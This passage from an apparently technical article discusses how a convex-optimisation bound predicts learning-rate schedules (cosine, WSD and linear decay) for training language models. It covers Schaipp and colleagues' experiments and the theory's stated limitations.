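Cosine and this WSD schedule should thus perform almost equally well if cosine's peak rate is about twice as high. Schaipp and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter Llama-style model with AdamW, using peak rates of 0.001 for cosine and 0.0005 for WSD. The validation loss had nearly the same shape as the bound, including a sudden drop when the WSD decay began. The factor of two also held for three model sizes on another text data set and for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by SGD with momentum. *IMU-1* set the WSD rate to 55% of the cosine peak based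 on preliminary experiments, independently of the theory.

The factor of two alone is weak support for the bound. Cosine averages half its peak rate over a run, and WSD with a 20% linear decay averages 90%, so just matching the average rates would require a cosine peak 1.8 times as high. The drop at the start of the decay is better evidence, because the final-loss bound reproduces it and the standard bound on the best loss reached so far does not. A worst-case lower bound and a simple convex problem with two weights also reproduce it.

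Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to make two training decisions. The first was how to extend a run. They had tuned WSD for 50,000 steps, with a best rate of about 0.001, and wanted to continue to 100,000 or 200,000 steps without repeating the constant phase. The bound suggested multiplying the rate after step 40,000 by 0.525 for the 100,000-step run and by 0.375 for the 200,000-step run. These factors are below 1/√2 and 1/2 because the first 40,000 steps had already used a rate too high for the longer runs.

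This lowered the validation loss of models with 124 million and 210 million parameters by about 0.01 compared with keeping the original rate. Matching that gain by training longer at the original rate would have taken about 6% more steps for the shorter extension and 7% more for the longer one. Starting the final decay at step 40,000 of 100,000 worked even better.

The second decision was how to set the peak rate for linear decay from the best rate for WSD with a 20% decay. According to the bound, the linear-decay rate should be about twice as high. Schaipp and colleagues tested this on the 124-million-parameter model with a grid of four rates and seven decay lengths, and the measured ratios followed the predicted curve closely. Linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% decay.

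In both applications, the bound gives ratios between learning rates but no starting value, because Δ and G are unknown before training, so practitioners still have to tune the rate in at least one run. The peak rate does not have to be exact, since doubling or halving the optimal value raises the bound on the excess loss by only 25%.

The theory assumes a convex loss, but neural network losses are not convex, and Schaipp and colleagues have no explanation for why the theory fits anyway. It also concerns SGD, whereas most of their experiments use AdamW. The ImageNet runs reduce the concern about the optimizer, but they make many passes over the same images, so overfitting could also affect their validation loss.

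The assumption of a fixed G is another weakness, because changing the learning rate changes the path of the weights and therefore the gradients along it. The sudden drop is clear in the bound only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero. In practice, noise from small batches or kinks in the loss can keep them large.

The bound also gives no step size above which training becomes unstable. It assumes gradients of length at most G, which cannot cause the runaway growth seen on a quadratic, so it cannot be used to predict divergence. While training its V4 models, DeepSeek encountered loss spikes that no one could have predicted from the convex analysis. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers and suppressed them by changing how the model assigns tokens to experts and by limiting the size of some activations.

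Finally, the best learning rate falls more slowly with training length than the formula Δ/(G√T) predicts. Going from 10.4 billion to 166.4 billion tokens should divide the best rate by four, but the measured factor was 2.4, and Poolside's exponent gives 2.1. One possible reason is that Δ grows with training length, because training with cross-entropy can keep moving the weights towards more distant solutions. If Δ grew like T^0.18, the formula would give the measured exponent of −0.32.
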